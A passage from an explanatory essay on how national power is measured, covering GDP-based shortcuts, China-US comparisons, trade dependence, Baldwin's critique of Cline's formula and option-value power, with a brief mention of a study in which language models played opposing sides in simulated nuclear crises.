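However, the shortcut can rank two economies differently from the net resources it is meant to estimate. After that doubling, P produces 400 units and needs 150, leaving 250, while Q produces 200 and needs 30, leaving 170. P now has more net resources than Q, where before it had fewer, but the shortcut still favours Q because both economies grew in the same proportion. In practice, people's needs tend to rise with their incomes, which makes such reversals less likely.

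None of these indicators measures a state's willingness to use its capabilities. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models acted for opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had nuclear superiority, by 57% to 43%, but won none of them because its opponents believed it would not use its weapons. With a deadline, the pattern reversed. Simulated crises are weak evidence about real states. Also, if GPT-5.2's goals put avoiding nuclear war above winning, losing may have been the better outcome.

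Even a measure that predicted every winner would support only part of the realist position, that relative means decide fights. These studies record each outcome as a win, a loss or a draw, so one side's success is the other's failure by definition. They therefore cannot show that a state becomes less able to irrigate its land or cure its sick when a rival grows. To test that, researchers would have to track how well a state can pursue many different goals while a rival's means grow and its own do not.

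### When both sides grow

The economic record of China and the United States is only indirect evidence on whether total power is fixed. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, China's GDP at market exchange rates rose from 10% of America's in 2000 to 78% in 2021, and China's economy grew more than tenfold. If both figures are right, America's economy also grew, by about 28% or more.

America's share of the two countries' combined GDP nevertheless fell from 91% to 56%. Mearsheimer would consider that a serious loss, since he thinks states want a lead over their rivals. But the American government had more to spend on better hospitals in 2021 than in 2000, though controlling the seas near Taiwan had probably become harder. Being most countries' largest trading partner is another goal that only one state can reach, and the Belfer Center notes that China has taken that place from the United States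 since 2001.

This rules out the strictest version of Gilpin's claim, at least if power means economic resources. It does not show how China's growth affected America's, since America might have grown faster or slower without it.

How far China has caught up with the United States depends on the measure used. China had about 4.25 times as many people as the United States, and the last two rows of the table use this ratio to apply Beckley's shortcut to the Belfer Center's figures.

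| Measure | China's figure divided by America's |
|---|---|
| CINC, 2007 | 1.40 |
| GDP adjusted for local prices, about 2021 | 1.15 |
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2021 | 0.78 |
| GDP × GDP per person, adjusted for local prices | 0.31 |
| GDP × GDP per person, at market exchange rates | 0.14 |

Given this wide spread, scholars unsurprisingly disagree about how many great powers there are. Lind (2024) cites Øystein Tunsjø's argument that the world again has two leading powers, and Beckley's argument in his book *Unrivaled* that America will remain the only superpower.

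Trade can increase both partners' means and also what each can do to the other. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a country's gain from trade is the same as the loss it would suffer if the trade stopped. *Power Analysis and World Politics* (Baldwin, 1979) builds on this by defining dependence as the loss from going without something. Buying sand abroad creates little dependence because sand is easy to find elsewhere, and buying caviar creates little because people can do without it.

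Suppose trade adds 10 units to each of two states. Each could now deprive the other of those 10 units by ending the trade. If one state finds other suppliers who could replace 8 of its 10 units, its partner could deprive it of only 2, but it could still deprive its partner of 10. It has gained an advantage over its partner without making the partner poorer.

The Atlantic Council's *China-US competition* presents an index of influence between pairs of states from 1960 to 2020. It combines how much the two states interact with how far one depends on the other in economic, political and security matters. Two states that come to rely on each other can both gain influence on this index without any other state losing it, which is impossible when power is measured as shares of a world total.

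Shares are also misleading when states have allies. Suppose three states have 10 units of arms each, A and B are allied against C, and a side's chance of winning a war is its share of the arms. If B grows to 20 units, A's share of the world's arms falls from 1/3 to 1/4. But the alliance's chance of defeating C rises from 67% to 75%, so A is safer as long as B stays loyal.

### Power to get whom to do what

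Baldwin objects to any single total. He argues that a statement about power means little unless it specifies, or at least implies, who is trying to get whom to do what. More power for one purpose can mean less for another. For example, nuclear weapons may help a state deter a nuclear attack, but they hinder it if it wants one of its citizens to become Secretary-General of the United Nations.

Baldwin suggests that when a strong state fails, as the United States did in Vietnam, its resources may not have suited the contest. He compares it to a card player who held "a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Analysts are often puzzled by such failures and tend to blame a lack of skill or will. Baldwin prefers his explanation partly because blaming poor leadership can excuse any estimate of a state's resources, however wrong.

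Baldwin mainly criticizes a formula by Ray Cline, a former senior CIA official. Cline added a state's scores for population and territory, economy, and military, then multiplied the sum by a score for strategic purpose and will. The United States came out at 35 units and the Soviet Union at 67.5. The American score for strategy was 0.3 and the Soviet score was 0.8, because Cline gave high marks to states with clear plans for expansion. Baldwin objects that Cline assumed a particular contest when he gave these marks, and did not make it explicit until late in his book.

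These differences would matter less if there were a political counterpart to money. Someone with savings can use them to pay a doctor or a builder, but a state cannot exchange its ability to deter an attack for leadership of the Third World. Baldwin allows that some resources, such as money, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises, are useful in many situations. But he thinks none is nearly as useful in politics as money is for buying things, and that analysts should therefore assume a resource works only in particular situations unless they have evidence that it works more widely.

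This also counts against preparing only for the worst, as a state might if it judged rivals by their capabilities and ignored their intentions. Preparing for the worst can leave a state less ready for other situations, whereas savings for a disaster can also pay for a small repair. A state that arms for a first nuclear strike may become less able to deter an attack, and one that prepares to dominate the world may find it harder to win other peoples' support.

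Option-value power is an average over goals, so it depends on how much weight each goal gets. Suppose two states can each deter an attack with probability 0.9 if both have nuclear weapons and 0.4 if neither does. Each can win a vote at the United Nations with probability 0.1 with the weapons and 0.5 without them. If the two goals are equally likely, each state has power 0.5 with the weapons and 0.45 without them, so arming both raises total power from 0.9 to 1. If each state is three times as likely to need the vote as to need deterrence, arming both lowers total power from 0.95 to 0.6.
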